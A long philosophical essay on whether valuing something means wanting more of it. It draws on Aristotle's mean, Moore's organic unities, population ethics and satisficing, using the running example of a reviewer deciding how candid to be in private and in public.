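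Hursthouse is therefore right that virtue cannot consist in amounts alone. But the contextual reading requires only that there can still be too much of something once the object, person, purpose and manner are settled, and her examples do not refute that. In the terms used for the reviewer, those four features belong to the context, and only the amount is the level.

Koehn (2012), in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, also defends Aristotle against Hursthouse. He understands the mean as what is enough for some objective, and says this doesn't require measurable units. A person can be too angry to settle a dispute even if nobody can count units of anger. Koehn adds that people who think of something as good in itself, rather than for an end, will be inclined to think more of it must be better.

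That may well explain some of the appeal of the maximising reading, but the link has exceptions in both directions. One can enjoy conversation for its own sake without wanting it to go on for ever. And something can be enough for an end without any larger amount being too much. One of Koehn's examples is a test score high enough for college entrance, but a higher score would also get the applicant in. More than enough is an excess only if it makes something go wrong, as when an archer draws the bow too tight and overshoots.

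### Why courage has no excess

Aristotle denies that anyone can be too courageous. A courageous person feels less fear than a coward and more than a rash person, but her response is the best one possible, so she cannot go beyond it to a better one. Hence virtue is a mean by definition, but "in respect of what is best and right, virtue is an extreme". He thinks it would be equally absurd to look for the right amount of cowardice, because cowardice is already a wrong amount of fear.

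Other things have no right amount for a different reason. Aristotle's examples are the emotions of spite, shamelessness and envy, and the acts of adultery, theft and murder. Adultery is wrong even with a suitable partner at a suitable moment. The philosopher W. F. R. Hardie took this to be a point about words, some of which name only the excessive or deficient part of a range. Martin thinks this is true of "cowardly" but not of "adultery", since adultery isn't too much of anything.

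Aristotle says that the names of these acts already imply that they are bad. *Aristotle's Ethics* argues that his condemnation of adultery still says more than that wrongful sex is wrong, because he also had reasons for thinking that marriage requires strict fidelity, and people could dispute those reasons.

### Frankness and honesty

Words for good things differ in a similar way. "Frankness" names a quantity, like candour on the reviewer's scale, and people can overdo it. "Honesty", understood as telling the truth as one should, already includes the right amount, so a remark can't be too honest in this sense.

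People do say "too honest", but they are then using "honest" as a quantity word, roughly a synonym for "frank". To know which sense a speaker has in mind, one has to ask whether she thinks a person could have too much honesty. This ambiguity may be partly why honesty is a disputed case. Colgrove (2024), in *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, reports that critics cite honesty, fair-mindedness and patience against Aristotle's claim that every virtue has a vice on either side. Colgrove thinks the doctrine survives these examples.

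Courage fits the distinction well. "Daring" is a quantity word, and a soldier can be too daring but not, in Aristotle's sense, too courageous. Losin follows Urmson in separating two quantities, fear and confidence, because someone can have too much of both and so make a show of boldness but then not hold out. Having the right amounts of both is still not enough for courage, since Aristotle does not count people as courageous if they stand firm only because they are optimistic or don't know about the danger.

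With generosity, the quantity is how much one gives. A generous portion is a large one, but a generous person in Aristotle's sense gives as she should. A gift of $100 could be reckless from a student and stingy from a millionaire.

Immanuel Kant objected that generous people, misers and spendthrifts act on different principles, not on one principle to different degrees. Young replies that Aristotle can agree. On his interpretation, misers see wealth as something to possess, spendthrifts as something to use, and generous people as something to use in building a worthwhile life. Generous people spend more than misers and less than spendthrifts because they understand money differently, and they need not be controlling a spendthrift's urge to give. If Young is right, a person can settle on a limited amount without restraining a desire for more.

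Justice is the hardest case. Young points out that Aristotle names injustice as its only opposing vice, and concedes that justice is a mean "not in the same way as the other virtues". A fine that is too heavy does not have too much justice in it. Someone who complained that a judge was "too just" would probably mean too strict. But justice is more than the right amount of strictness. Two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should get the same sentence, and a judge could violate this even if each sentence, on its own, was within a reasonable range. The meaning of "justice" does include getting things right, but justice is not the best level of any one quantity.

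### Does the definition settle the question?

A defender of the maximising reading could object that this is true by definition. If "honesty" means telling the truth as one should, nobody can have too much of it, so she can still say that valuing honesty means maximising it.

She can say this. Suppose the right level of frankness is 9 in the office and 4 in the meeting, and a remark scores 10 for honesty at the right level and loses a point for each degree above or below it. Someone who maximises honesty will then choose 9 in the office and 4 in the meeting, as the restrained reviewer does. But people can no longer work out how frank to be from the instruction "maximise honesty". A colleague who thinks 7 is right in the meeting could follow the same instruction and say much more.

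Aristotle was aware of this kind of emptiness. In Book 6 he remarks that someone who knows only that the right medicines are the ones medical experts prescribe hasn't learned medicine.

The definition doesn't prove the contextual reading either. Someone who believes that people should always say everything they think will agree that honesty is telling the truth as one should, and add that this means level 10 frankness in every setting. To answer her, one has to argue about the effects of frankness in front of an audience. So when a person says "I value honesty", the useful question is whether she would always prefer more frankness, other things equal.

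Aristotle says the right amount is the one that a person with practical wisdom, a learned skill in judging particular cases, would choose. He doesn't think rules could replace this judgement, but he advises people to lean away from the mistake they are most prone to. Losin compares this to an archer aiming into a crosswind. A reviewer who tends to be harsher than she intends might aim at level 3 to land on 4, but the advice only helps if she already knows roughly where 4 is.

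## Whether context changes the worth of a value or only its effects

Two reviewers can agree that the right level of candour is 9 in the office and 4 in the meeting, but disagree about why 9 is too high in the meeting. One may think that candour is worth just as much in front of an audience but does more damage there, while the other may think that it is worth little there, or is even bad. Both reviewers make the same remarks as each other in each place, but only the first believes that she is giving up something good when she holds back in the meeting.

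### Three explanations of the same choice

When the reviewer's best level was calculated from benefits and harms, raising candour from 4 to 9 made a remark about 5 points better in the office and 12 points worse in the meeting. Suppose that three reviewers, Nina, Maya and Clara, accept these totals, and that they all value candour for its own sake. In the office, each of them gives the extra candour 12 points and takes off 7 for the colleague's discomfort. In the meeting, they count differently:

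| Reviewer | Worth of the extra candour | Harm to the colleague | Badness of the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 12 | −24 | 0 | −12 |
| Maya | 12 | −7 | −17 | −12 |
| Clara | −5 | −7 | 0 | −12 |

Nina thinks the audience changes only the effects of candour, because the colleague suffers more when others are listening. Maya thinks he suffers no more than he would in the office, but that blunt criticism and an audience are a bad combination. Clara thinks the audience changes the worth of the candour itself.

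We can't tell from their choices in these two settings who holds which view. They would also agree when they are unsure of the setting. Suppose the office door is open, and being overheard would be as bad as speaking in the meeting. Bluntness gains 5 points if nobody overhears and loses 12 if somebody does, so each would be blunt only if she were more than 12/17, or about 71%, sure that nobody would overhear.

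If nothing could hurt the colleague, Nina would be as blunt in the meeting as in the office, but Maya and Clara would still count the extra candour as a loss of 5 points. The maximising reading can therefore be true only of Nina, even though Maya thinks candour has the same positive worth everywhere. The bad combination consists only of the candour and the audience, so Maya can't hold it constant while the candour increases. With everything else equal, she prefers less candour in the meeting.

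### Organic unities and conditional goods

Maya's explanation follows the philosopher G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from that sum *organic unities*. The examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) include tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork that are far more useful together than either is alone.

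Moore applied the idea to the pleasure some people take in others' suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, he held that even this pleasure is good in itself, but that it belongs to a larger whole, pleasure-at-suffering, which is bad enough to outweigh it. He could then maintain that whatever is good in itself is equally good in any context.

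*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* contrasts Moore's interpretation with one that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended, on which parts can change their value when they enter a whole, so the whole needs no additional value. Clara explains the meeting this way. Her row of the table differs from Maya's only in that the 17 points belong to the candour instead of the combination, and the total is the same.

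Korsgaard's interpretation suits *conditional goods*, which are good only if some condition holds. Immanuel Kant thought happiness was a conditional good. As Brown presents his view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If happiness is a conditional good, a torturer's contentment is not good at all. On Moore's approach, his contentment is as good as anybody else's but combines badly with his vice.

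Some philosophers doubt that there are any organic unities. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions Moore's principle, using pleasure at another's misfortune as its main example. Others apply the idea widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Ruth Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else may not improve the life, because the pleasure is out of balance with the rest. If she is right, adding more of a good thing can fail to improve the whole, even though the thing itself is worth no less.

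### What a restrained reviewer gives up

The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can rationally regret the outcome of a choice she knows was right. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, gives the example of a mayor who builds a highway through a forest to relieve congestion. She is right to build it but reasonably regrets losing the forest. Philosophers usually use such cases to argue that there are several basic values. If there were only one, they say, the better option would contain more of it and there would be nothing to regret.

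The example also requires the forest to keep its worth when the mayor chooses the highway. If the need for a road made the forest worthless, the mayor would have lost nothing. Similarly, Nina and Maya should think that the mild remark lost them 12 points of candour, which they can reasonably regret, but Clara should not regret the missing candour at all.

Clara may still have other regrets. She may wish that she and her colleague had been alone, since candour would have been worth something then. She may also be sorry that the committee never learned how serious the flaw was, but that regret is about an effect of candour. To find out which view a reviewer holds, we would have to ask what she wishes had been different. If she still wishes she had been franker with the committee, even though she believes it already knew everything and nobody would have been hurt, she thinks candour kept its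 worth.

### Reasons that change sides

Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, sides with Clara against Moore and argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. He appeals to an essential link between values and reasons. Applied to the meeting, the idea would be that candour is worth something there only if it gives the reviewer some reason to be candid.

Dancy is also known for *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Holists distinguish several roles that a fact can play:

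- A *favouring* consideration itself counts in favour of the act. The flaw in the paper favours telling the colleague about it.
- An *enabling* condition lets another fact count, without being a reason itself. If the colleague already knew about the flaw, its existence would be no reason to tell him. But his ignorance alone is no reason to tell him either, since there are countless things he doesn't know.
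- An *intensifying* condition makes another fact count for more. The flaw is a stronger reason for the reviewer to speak if nobody else is able to spot it.

An audience could disable the reviewer's reason to be blunt or turn it into a reason not to be. Or, as Nina thinks, it could leave her reason as it was and supply a stronger opposing one. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's example of a feature that seems to be disabled. Suppose some extra people come into existence with lives worth living, though worse than everybody else's, and nobody loses by it. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse. Dancy asks how both claims can be true.

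*Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore against Dancy. It argues that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly, and that constant values preserve the link between values and reasons that Dancy relies on. Maya can accept this link. She would say that the worth of candour gives her a reason to be blunt in the meeting, but the bad combination gives her a stronger reason not to be. Clara denies that Maya has the weaker reason at all, so the link can't settle their disagreement until we know whether she has it.

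### Kagan's additive fallacy

People often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by as he dies. Neither man seems to behave worse, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't in itself matter morally in euthanasia either.

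Kagan (1988) objects to this type of argument in *The additive fallacy*. Brown reports that Kagan thinks it covertly assumes value is additive, so that a factor must make the same difference wherever it occurs. The assumption fails if factors interact. Suppose a remark's value is its candour multiplied by its relevance, which runs from 0 to 1. Raising candour from 4 to 9 adds nothing when relevance is 0, but adds 5 points when relevance is 1. Someone who compared only irrelevant remarks would wrongly conclude that candour never matters.

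A defender of the maximising reading generalises too far if she infers that blunter remarks are better everywhere because they are better in the office. So does an opponent who infers that candour has no worth anywhere because it adds nothing in one meeting. But one matched pair in which a reviewer prefers less candour still refutes the maximising reading, which holds that more candour is always better.

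### Candour that was asked for

A defender of constant worth can reply that Clara has described her value too broadly. Perhaps she values only candour that was asked for. Her colleague asked for her full opinion in the office, but nobody asked for it in the meeting. Requested candour can then be worth the same everywhere, and the blunt public remark would have contained none of it.

Something like this is always possible, as Brown proves for a precise version of the idea. He treats an outcome as a complete description and its parts as the less specific statements that follow from it. Whatever values someone gives to complete outcomes, one can assign values to the parts so that they add up correctly. To illustrate Kant's view, Brown gives a virtuous, happy person 6 points, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2, and a vicious, happy one 0. Applying his method to these numbers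 gives the following values:

| Statement about the person | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

Exactly three of these statements are true of any given person. The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person and add up to 6, while the first three are true of a vicious, happy person and add up to 0. The other two totals are also correct.

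Kant's view conflicts only with a cruder rule, under which the value of "she is virtuous and happy" is the value of "she is virtuous" plus the value of "she is happy". Brown shows that this rule is absurd. "She is happy and she is happy" means the same as "she is happy", but the rule would make it worth twice as much, which is possible only if both are worth nothing. The rule fails because it counts twice whatever the two statements have in common.

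Since suitable parts always exist, finding some is no evidence that value is constant. We need an independent reason for the new description, just as we do when we redescribe outcomes to save the axioms of decision theory. Hardly anyone, for example, separately values the fact that a person is not both vicious and happy. Brown grants that his method doesn't explain why a whole has the value it does, and claims only that additivity is compatible with any ranking of wholes.

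"Candour that was asked for" is better because it leads to predictions. If Clara values it, she should be blunt in a meeting where people have asked for her full opinion, and restrained with a colleague who hasn't. If she is restrained in the meeting too, her defender could add another condition, such as that the request was sincere. After enough additions, the value becomes "candour where candour is good", which is as empty an instruction as "maximise honesty".

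Even a successful redescription can make the maximising reading true only of Clara and requested candour, not of Clara and candour.

Brown doubts that the worth of candour itself matters in practice. Nobody can be candid without being candid to someone in some setting, just as nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Half of a painting, by contrast, can hang on a wall by itself, so it makes sense to ask how good it is alone. He argues that only the values of complete outcomes matter for deciding what to do, but leaves open whether incomplete outcomes can still merit attitudes such as desire or aversion. If he is right, Maya and Clara disagree mainly about attitudes, including whether regret is fitting.

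The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Brown discusses, goes further and denies that highly indeterminate states have any value. For example, "She is candid" could be true in ways that differ greatly in value. On a view like Zimmerman's, Maya and Clara would both be wrong to give candour a number before specifying the rest of the situation.

### Looking for a missing effect

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a rule for when one thing's value should depend on another, given a model of what causes what. He defines the value of *a* conditional on *b* as the value of both together minus the value of *b* alone. If *b* makes no difference to the value that *a* adds, the two are *value independent*.

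Vassend gives the example of an antibiotic that relieves symptoms but can cause an adverse reaction, especially in patients with a certain risk factor. The value of giving the drug depends on whether the patient has the risk factor. But once we assume that the symptoms improve and that there is no reaction, the risk factor should make no further difference to that value. If researchers discovered that the risk factor didn't contribute to reactions, it should make no difference even without those assumptions.

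Vassend's general rule is that once a thing's direct effects are given, its value should not depend on anything except its own causes. The rule applies only if the model includes every effect that any two of its variables share. For example, if a drug and a risk factor both contribute to an adverse reaction, leaving the reaction out of the model would make the risk factor seem to change the worth of the drug itself.

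In the reviewer's case, candour corresponds to the drug, the audience to the risk factor, and humiliation to the reaction. Suppose she specifies how humiliated her colleague is and what everybody has learned, and still thinks the blunt remark is worth less with an audience. Under the rule, she should then look for a shared effect she has left out. Perhaps junior researchers who watch a harsh public review become afraid to present their own work. If she finds such an effect, she should explain her restraint in the same way as Nina.

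However, Clara's explanation is consistent with the rule, because Vassend explicitly allows a thing's causal history to affect its value. If a reviewer speaks candidly because somebody asked her to, the request is part of that history, and her candour may be worth more than unrequested candour with the same effects. An audience that makes her tone down her remarks is also a cause of how candid she is. Vassend's main argument for the rule also assumes that we should value an intervention only for its causal effects, an assumption Maya and Clara could reject. He claims only that rational decisions should often follow the rule.

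### An added life in a small and a large population

Population ethics studies how good outcomes are when they contain different numbers of people. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) defends the view that increases in population have more value when the population is small, even apart from their effects on existing people. Philosophers call such theories *variable value* views. In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) says that Hurka supports his view by pointing out how hard people will work to save the last few members of an endangered species.

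That comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people may simply value the survival of the species. Each remaining animal would then matter more because it has a greater effect on whether the species survives.

In the version that Greaves, in *Population axiology*, sets out, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size. The function rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. A simple choice for a population of *n* people is

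value = average welfare × 100*n*/(*n* + 100).

Suppose that everyone has a welfare of 10, and compare adding one more such life with adding a life at 5, which is also well worth living:

| Existing population | Value before | Change from adding a life at 10 | Change from adding a life at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| 900 | 900 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The new person's life is equally good for her in both populations, and nobody else gains or loses anything, so Nina can't explain the difference by effects on other people. Maya and Clara could each describe it in a way that fits the formula exactly. Maya could say that each life always contributes its full welfare, but the whole has a negative value of its own, about −9 for the population of 10 and −8,100 for the population of 900. Clara could say that a life at welfare 10 is worth about 9.1 points in the small population and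 1 point in the large one.

Variable value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because they multiply a population's average welfare by a number that depends on its size and has a fixed limit, here 100. But on this version, adding a life worth living can make the world worse, as in the bottom right of the table. James Hudson criticises Hurka's view in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*. In Sider's retelling, Hudson's argument relies on the example of ancient Egypt, as Huemer's objection to caps did.

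Sider replies with a formula in which the worth of extra lives shrinks without becoming negative. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full, divides the next person's by a number *r* slightly above 1, the next by *r*², and so on. Adding a happy life always increases the total. The worth of something can therefore vary with context even though more of it is always better, as the maximising reading requires. Sider does not endorse the formula, and Greaves points out that it favours inequality. If *r* is 1.1, two people with welfare of 100 and 20 count for about 118, but two people with 60 each count for only about 115.

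Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, ask how quickly the worth of added lives can plausibly fall. They imagine a vast future in which most people are much better off than a happy professor today, and assume that adding a life like the professor's would not make that future worse. Under the formula above, adding a life half as good as the average makes things worse once there are more than 100 people. To prevent this in a population of a trillion, we would have to replace both 100s in the formula with at least a trillion.

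With a trillion in the formula, 120 billion lives at a welfare of 0.1 are better than a billion lives at 10. The theory still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form, but it accepts many particular judgements that seem just as repugnant. Spears and Stefánsson argue that people who reject adding up welfare because of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore gain little by adopting a variable value view. They don't claim that the particular judgements are wrong.

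Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories on which value is not additive agree with some additive theory when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect. In the original formula, for example, the 901st and 902nd lives at 10 are worth almost exactly the same. Someone who can make only small changes to a very large population can therefore treat the worth of each added life as constant, even if she believes it depends on the population's size.

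## Settling for enough

People sometimes stop short of the maximum even though they think more would be better. Suppose the reviewer has drafted a remark for the office at level 7. She believes level 9 would be better, all things considered, but she thinks 7 is good enough and keeps it. Economists and philosophers call this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

The satisficing reviewer ranks level 9 above level 7 but still doesn't pursue it. She accepts *more is better* but rejects both *choose the most* and *choose the best*. If her preference peaked at 7, she would think 9 worse, and if she reached satiation at 7, she would think 9 no better.

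Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, separates how much people want from how they pursue it. A satisficer can have huge ambitions, like someone who will settle for being a millionaire by thirty, and an optimiser can want very little. For candour, this gives four kinds of reviewer:

| | Always prefers more candour | Preference peaks at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the best | Makes the most candid remark she can | Revises until the remark is exactly 4 |
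| Settles for enough | Accepts anything from 7 up | Accepts anything from 3 to 5 |

### Simon's stopping rule

Traditional economic theory assumed that people know their options, rank them consistently and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people can or do make these calculations in complicated situations. He proposed a simpler procedure. A person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, at a boundary Simon called her *aspiration level*. She then examines her options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

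The procedure can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ different ways. Simon tried two such positions and found that a player who looks for a clearly winning line, without checking that it is the best, could need to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

Simon also describes someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. An obvious objection is that the seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller does prefer $25,000, but nobody is offering him more than $16,000 when he accepts it.

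Simon suggests that aspiration levels rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. A satisficer can therefore stop at different points in different situations even though her preference stays the same. If the reviewer settles for 7 in the office and 4 in the meeting, she may want the same candour in both places but have given up on finding a blunter remark that would work in public.

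### The cost of looking further

Stopping early can be the best policy when searching takes time or effort. Suppose that each draft the reviewer writes is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and that writing it takes time worth 2 points to her. She keeps writing drafts until one reaches her threshold.

| Threshold | Average number of drafts | Average cost | Average quality of the accepted draft | Quality minus cost |
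|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 40 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best threshold is 80, so she should keep writing until a draft reaches that quality. If she has a draft of quality 80, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, and would then be better by 10 points on average. Writing it would therefore gain her 2 points on average, which equals the 2 points she gives up by writing it.

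Simon derives a similar rule for the house seller. The lowest price he should accept today is the price he can expect to get if he waits and sets his later prices in the best way. But to calculate this price, he would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. Simon thinks a real seller will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust his price until he gets an offer he accepts.

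Because people often lack this information, Schmidtz denies that satisficing is merely optimising with search costs included. An optimiser stops when she judges that looking further isn't worthwhile, whereas a satisficer stops because what she has found is good enough. Both might stop at the same draft, but the satisficer doesn't need to estimate her chances of writing a better one.

### Turning down something better

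The philosopher Tucker reports a consensus that people who don't know all their options can appropriately settle for the best one they know of, as long as it is good enough. Simon himself wrote in a later article that a firm with several satisfactory options will choose the best of those it knows.

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) makes the stronger claim that a rational person may reject the better option for one that is good enough, even when she knows about both and could have either.

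In Slote's first example, it is mid-afternoon and you are neither hungry nor full. There is a refrigerator of free snacks next to your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You don't take one because you are fine as you are, not because you are on a diet, too busy to eat or worried about spoiling your dinner. Slote finds nothing irrational in this. He doesn't regard you as an ascetic either, since ascetics keep their enjoyments to a minimum, while a moderate person wants more of them up to a point.

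This example may not be satisficing. If you don't think the snack would do you any good this afternoon, you aren't giving up anything better, and your preference has just levelled off or peaked. Slote recognises the problem and turns to a case with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale gets one wish and asks for enough money for his family to live comfortably. He admits that he would be better off with more, but doesn't change his mind when the wish-granter asks if he is sure. Slote points out that fairy tales are full of moralising about human folly, but generally don't criticise a hero for such a wish.

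If Slote describes the hero correctly, the hero always prefers more well-being for himself, as the maximising reading requires, but knowingly chooses less. It is debatable, though, how much of Slote's work concerns people like this. Tucker once thought Slote defended satisficing, but later withdrew that view.

### Pettit's objection

In 1984, the philosopher Philip Pettit replied to an earlier version of Slote's argument. He suggested that a hero who asks for less may be afraid of offending the wish-granter or of being corrupted by wealth. Such a hero would be choosing what he thinks is best for himself, and money would be only part of that. Slote accepts that some people have these motives but sees no reason to assume that everyone who asks for less has them.

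Pettit also objected that a hero without any such motive rejects what he judges better for no reason. The hero can say that the smaller sum is enough, but so is the larger one, so this can't be a reason to choose the smaller. He does have a reason to choose the larger sum, because it would make him better off.

This objection is hard to answer when the person choosing can see both options. Suppose the reviewer has two finished drafts, at levels 7 and 9, and could deliver either with equal ease. She thinks the blunter draft is better. "Level 7 is enough" doesn't explain why she chooses the milder one. An observer might reasonably suspect that she doesn't think the blunter draft is better, or that she is sparing herself an awkward conversation.

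Slote could reply that a reason to take more makes it sensible to take more without making it irrational to decline. The hero seems sane, which gives this reply some support. But the reply shows only that his choice is permissible, and Pettit can still ask what reason he has for making it. *We Are Optimizers* points out that people who defend satisficing when the best option is equally available have to argue that optimising isn't necessary. Some of them even question whether preferences must be transitive.

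When there is no best option, any choice means rejecting something better. If the hero can wish for any number of happy years, he could always have named a higher number than he did. The philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that every choice in this situation is irrational. Many others, including Slote, think the hero can rationally pick an arbitrarily high number. If they are right, rejecting a better option isn't always irrational. But that doesn't help the reviewer, because her scale has a maximum of 10.

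### Satisficing for the sake of a whole life

When a person has already ranked the options, Schmidtz largely agrees with Pettit and finds it hard to see the point of choosing anything but the best. He defends satisficing on the grounds that people usually have to look for their options and have many other things to do.

People often pursue narrow goals for the sake of broader ones. In Schmidtz's example, someone wants better clothes because he cares about his appearance, cares about his appearance because he wants a promotion, and wants the promotion because he cares about his career. All these goals may serve the goal of making his life as a whole go well. A *local* optimum is the best outcome for one part of life, and a *global* optimum is the best outcome for the whole. Someone who sought a local optimum in everything would spend far too much time on clothes, so a person who wants the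 best life overall will often satisfice.

The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that before looking for a house, he listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first one he saw had 85%, so he bought it. Schmidtz suspects that such a rule works best for people who know exactly what they want. For people who don't, he recommends setting a time limit and then taking whatever they like best.

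Low stakes are another reason to satisfice. Someone who wanted to optimise her choice of toothpaste would have to work out when trying another brand was no longer worth the trouble, and working that out may not be worth the trouble either.

Schmidtz's account may also cover some people who turn down small pleasures. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a Metapsychology review of an essay collection, describes Kate, who declines chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. If she wants to get back to work or is watching her weight, she is giving up some enjoyment for something she values more. In his essay in the collection, Slote calls this view "instrumentally rational satisficing".

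But Schmidtz's account can't justify the choice Slote's hero makes, because he has nothing to search for and no other pursuit that a larger sum would harm. It also still requires choosing the best life as a whole, although that life may contain only moderate amounts of candour, pleasure and money.

### Doing enough good

Satisficing also has a moral version. Ordinary consequentialism requires people to do whatever would be best, which could mean giving away most of what they own. *Satisficing* notes that common sense disagrees: donating 50% is better than donating 5%, but nobody is obliged to donate 50%. Satisficing consequentialists conclude that people only have to do enough good. They might define "enough" as a fixed amount or as a proportion of the most good a person could do.

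The philosopher Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that such theories let people prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose saving five lives is good enough. Ten people are trapped, and a machine will rescue them all if you leave it alone, but you could switch it off after it has freed five. The theory permits this because five people would survive, even though doing nothing would be easier and would save all ten. If "enough" means 90% of the best possible result, you may still switch the machine off after nine.

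Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, accepts this objection and changes where the limit applies. He argues that morality should let people do less than the best only when the best would be too much to ask. On his proposal, an act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either

- acceptably burdensome, or
- no more burdensome than the act itself.

Leaving the machine alone is no burden, so switching it off is wrong. To see how the rule works when doing good is hard, suppose that 3 is the greatest acceptable burden:

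| Option | Good done | Burden | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 2 | 0 | No |
| Hand out food locally | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Run a badly planned appeal across the city | 8 | 8 | No |
| Run a well-planned appeal across the city | 10 | 8 | Yes |

Staying at home is wrong because handing out food does more good at an acceptable burden. Nobody has to run an appeal, but anyone who takes on a burden of 8 must do as much good as she can at that burden.

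Chappell measures burdens by the willpower an act requires, not by how much the person loses. Suppose you had to donate a large part of your savings. Now suppose you had already set up that donation while sleepwalking and only had to refrain from cancelling it. You would lose the same amount of money either way, but Chappell thinks that refraining is easier and therefore less demanding. He doesn't set a single limit on required willpower for every situation. For example, he thinks the limit should never excuse someone from doing an enormous amount of good that would take only slightly more effort.

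The third row of the table is awkward for him. The badly planned appeal does more good than handing out food, and takes more effort, but it is wrong, whereas handing out food is permissible. Someone who isn't going to plan her appeal well would have to do less good to avoid acting wrongly.

*When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes that the ratio of good to burden must be high enough, instead of setting a threshold for either one. If the minimum were one point of good for each point of burden, the badly planned appeal would be permissible. This simple rule would need an addition to cover staying at home, where the burden is zero and the ratio is undefined.

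Chappell concedes Pettit's main point about choosing less. On Chappell's repaired view, only a burden can justify a worse outcome, and people must choose the best of equally burdensome options.

### Good enough for what?

Michael Stocker, who defended rational regret, also argued that good choices need not maximise value. He thought that when we choose well, we aim at what is good enough in a concrete situation. In the office, for example, the reviewer wants this colleague to understand the flaw in this paper and be able to fix it. Once she has a remark that would achieve that, she may see no need to ask whether another would be more valuable.

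A maximiser can reply that this is only a claim about how people should deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many consequentialists distinguish a *criterion of right action*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, a way of choosing what to do. Constantly trying to maximise good consequences may itself lead to worse ones. Consequentialists can therefore tell the reviewer to think about her colleague and his paper, while holding that the right remark is the one with the best consequences.

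Stocker's view is harder to dismiss if the reviewer values candour only because it helps her colleague fix the paper, and level 7 gives him all the help he can use. Pettit can't then accuse her of rejecting something better, but she is no longer satisficing, because she has reached satiation.

### Telling satisficers apart

A person's choice of level 7 therefore doesn't show whether she is satisficing or has a preference that peaks or goes flat there. We can learn more by asking how she would react to an unexpected increase. Suppose an assistant replaces her remark with one at level 9 before she delivers it, and the change burdens nobody. If she was satisficing, she should think the new remark is better. If her preference goes flat at 7, she shouldn't mind either way, and if it peaks at 7, she should want her own version back.

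The same question would help interpret the survey of people's ideal levels of happiness. Someone who picked 75 may have thought that 95 would be better but that 75 was enough. Her answer would then be no evidence against the maximising reading.

A satisficer still prefers more of what she values, so satisficing can't give the contextual reading an example of someone who values a thing without preferring more of it. It can explain how someone with a peaked preference manages without knowing exactly where her peak is. If the best level of candour in the meeting is near 4, a reviewer who accepts anything from 3 to 5 will lose little by not looking further, especially if she can't reliably judge fine differences in candour.

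## Respecting a value without promoting it

Satisficers and maximisers disagree about how hard to pursue a valued thing, but both treat it as an amount they could raise. The contextual reading shares this assumption, which several philosophers think is wrong for many values. In their view, someone who values honesty will above all be honest, whatever effect this has on the amount of honesty in the world.

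### One lie to prevent five

Suppose the reviewer learns that five colleagues are each about to lie to a funding committee about how many patients dropped out of a trial. She can get all five to tell the truth by falsely telling them that the committee already has the records. Suppose also that nobody would ever discover any of the lies and that each would do equally little harm, so that honesty is the only issue.

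Suppose someone can prevent five lies by telling one. If she wants there to be as few lies as possible, she should lie. If she thinks valuing honesty means being honest herself, she should not. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, contrasts these two responses. To *promote* a value is to act so that there is more of it overall, even if one fails to show it in one's own conduct. To *honour* a value is to show it in one's own conduct, even if there is less of it overall as a result. Consequentialists think people should always promote values, while their opponents think at least some values should be honoured.

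Pettit's example is pacifism. One pacifist refuses ever to fight, while another would fight if doing so would end all wars. The two often agree in practice. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

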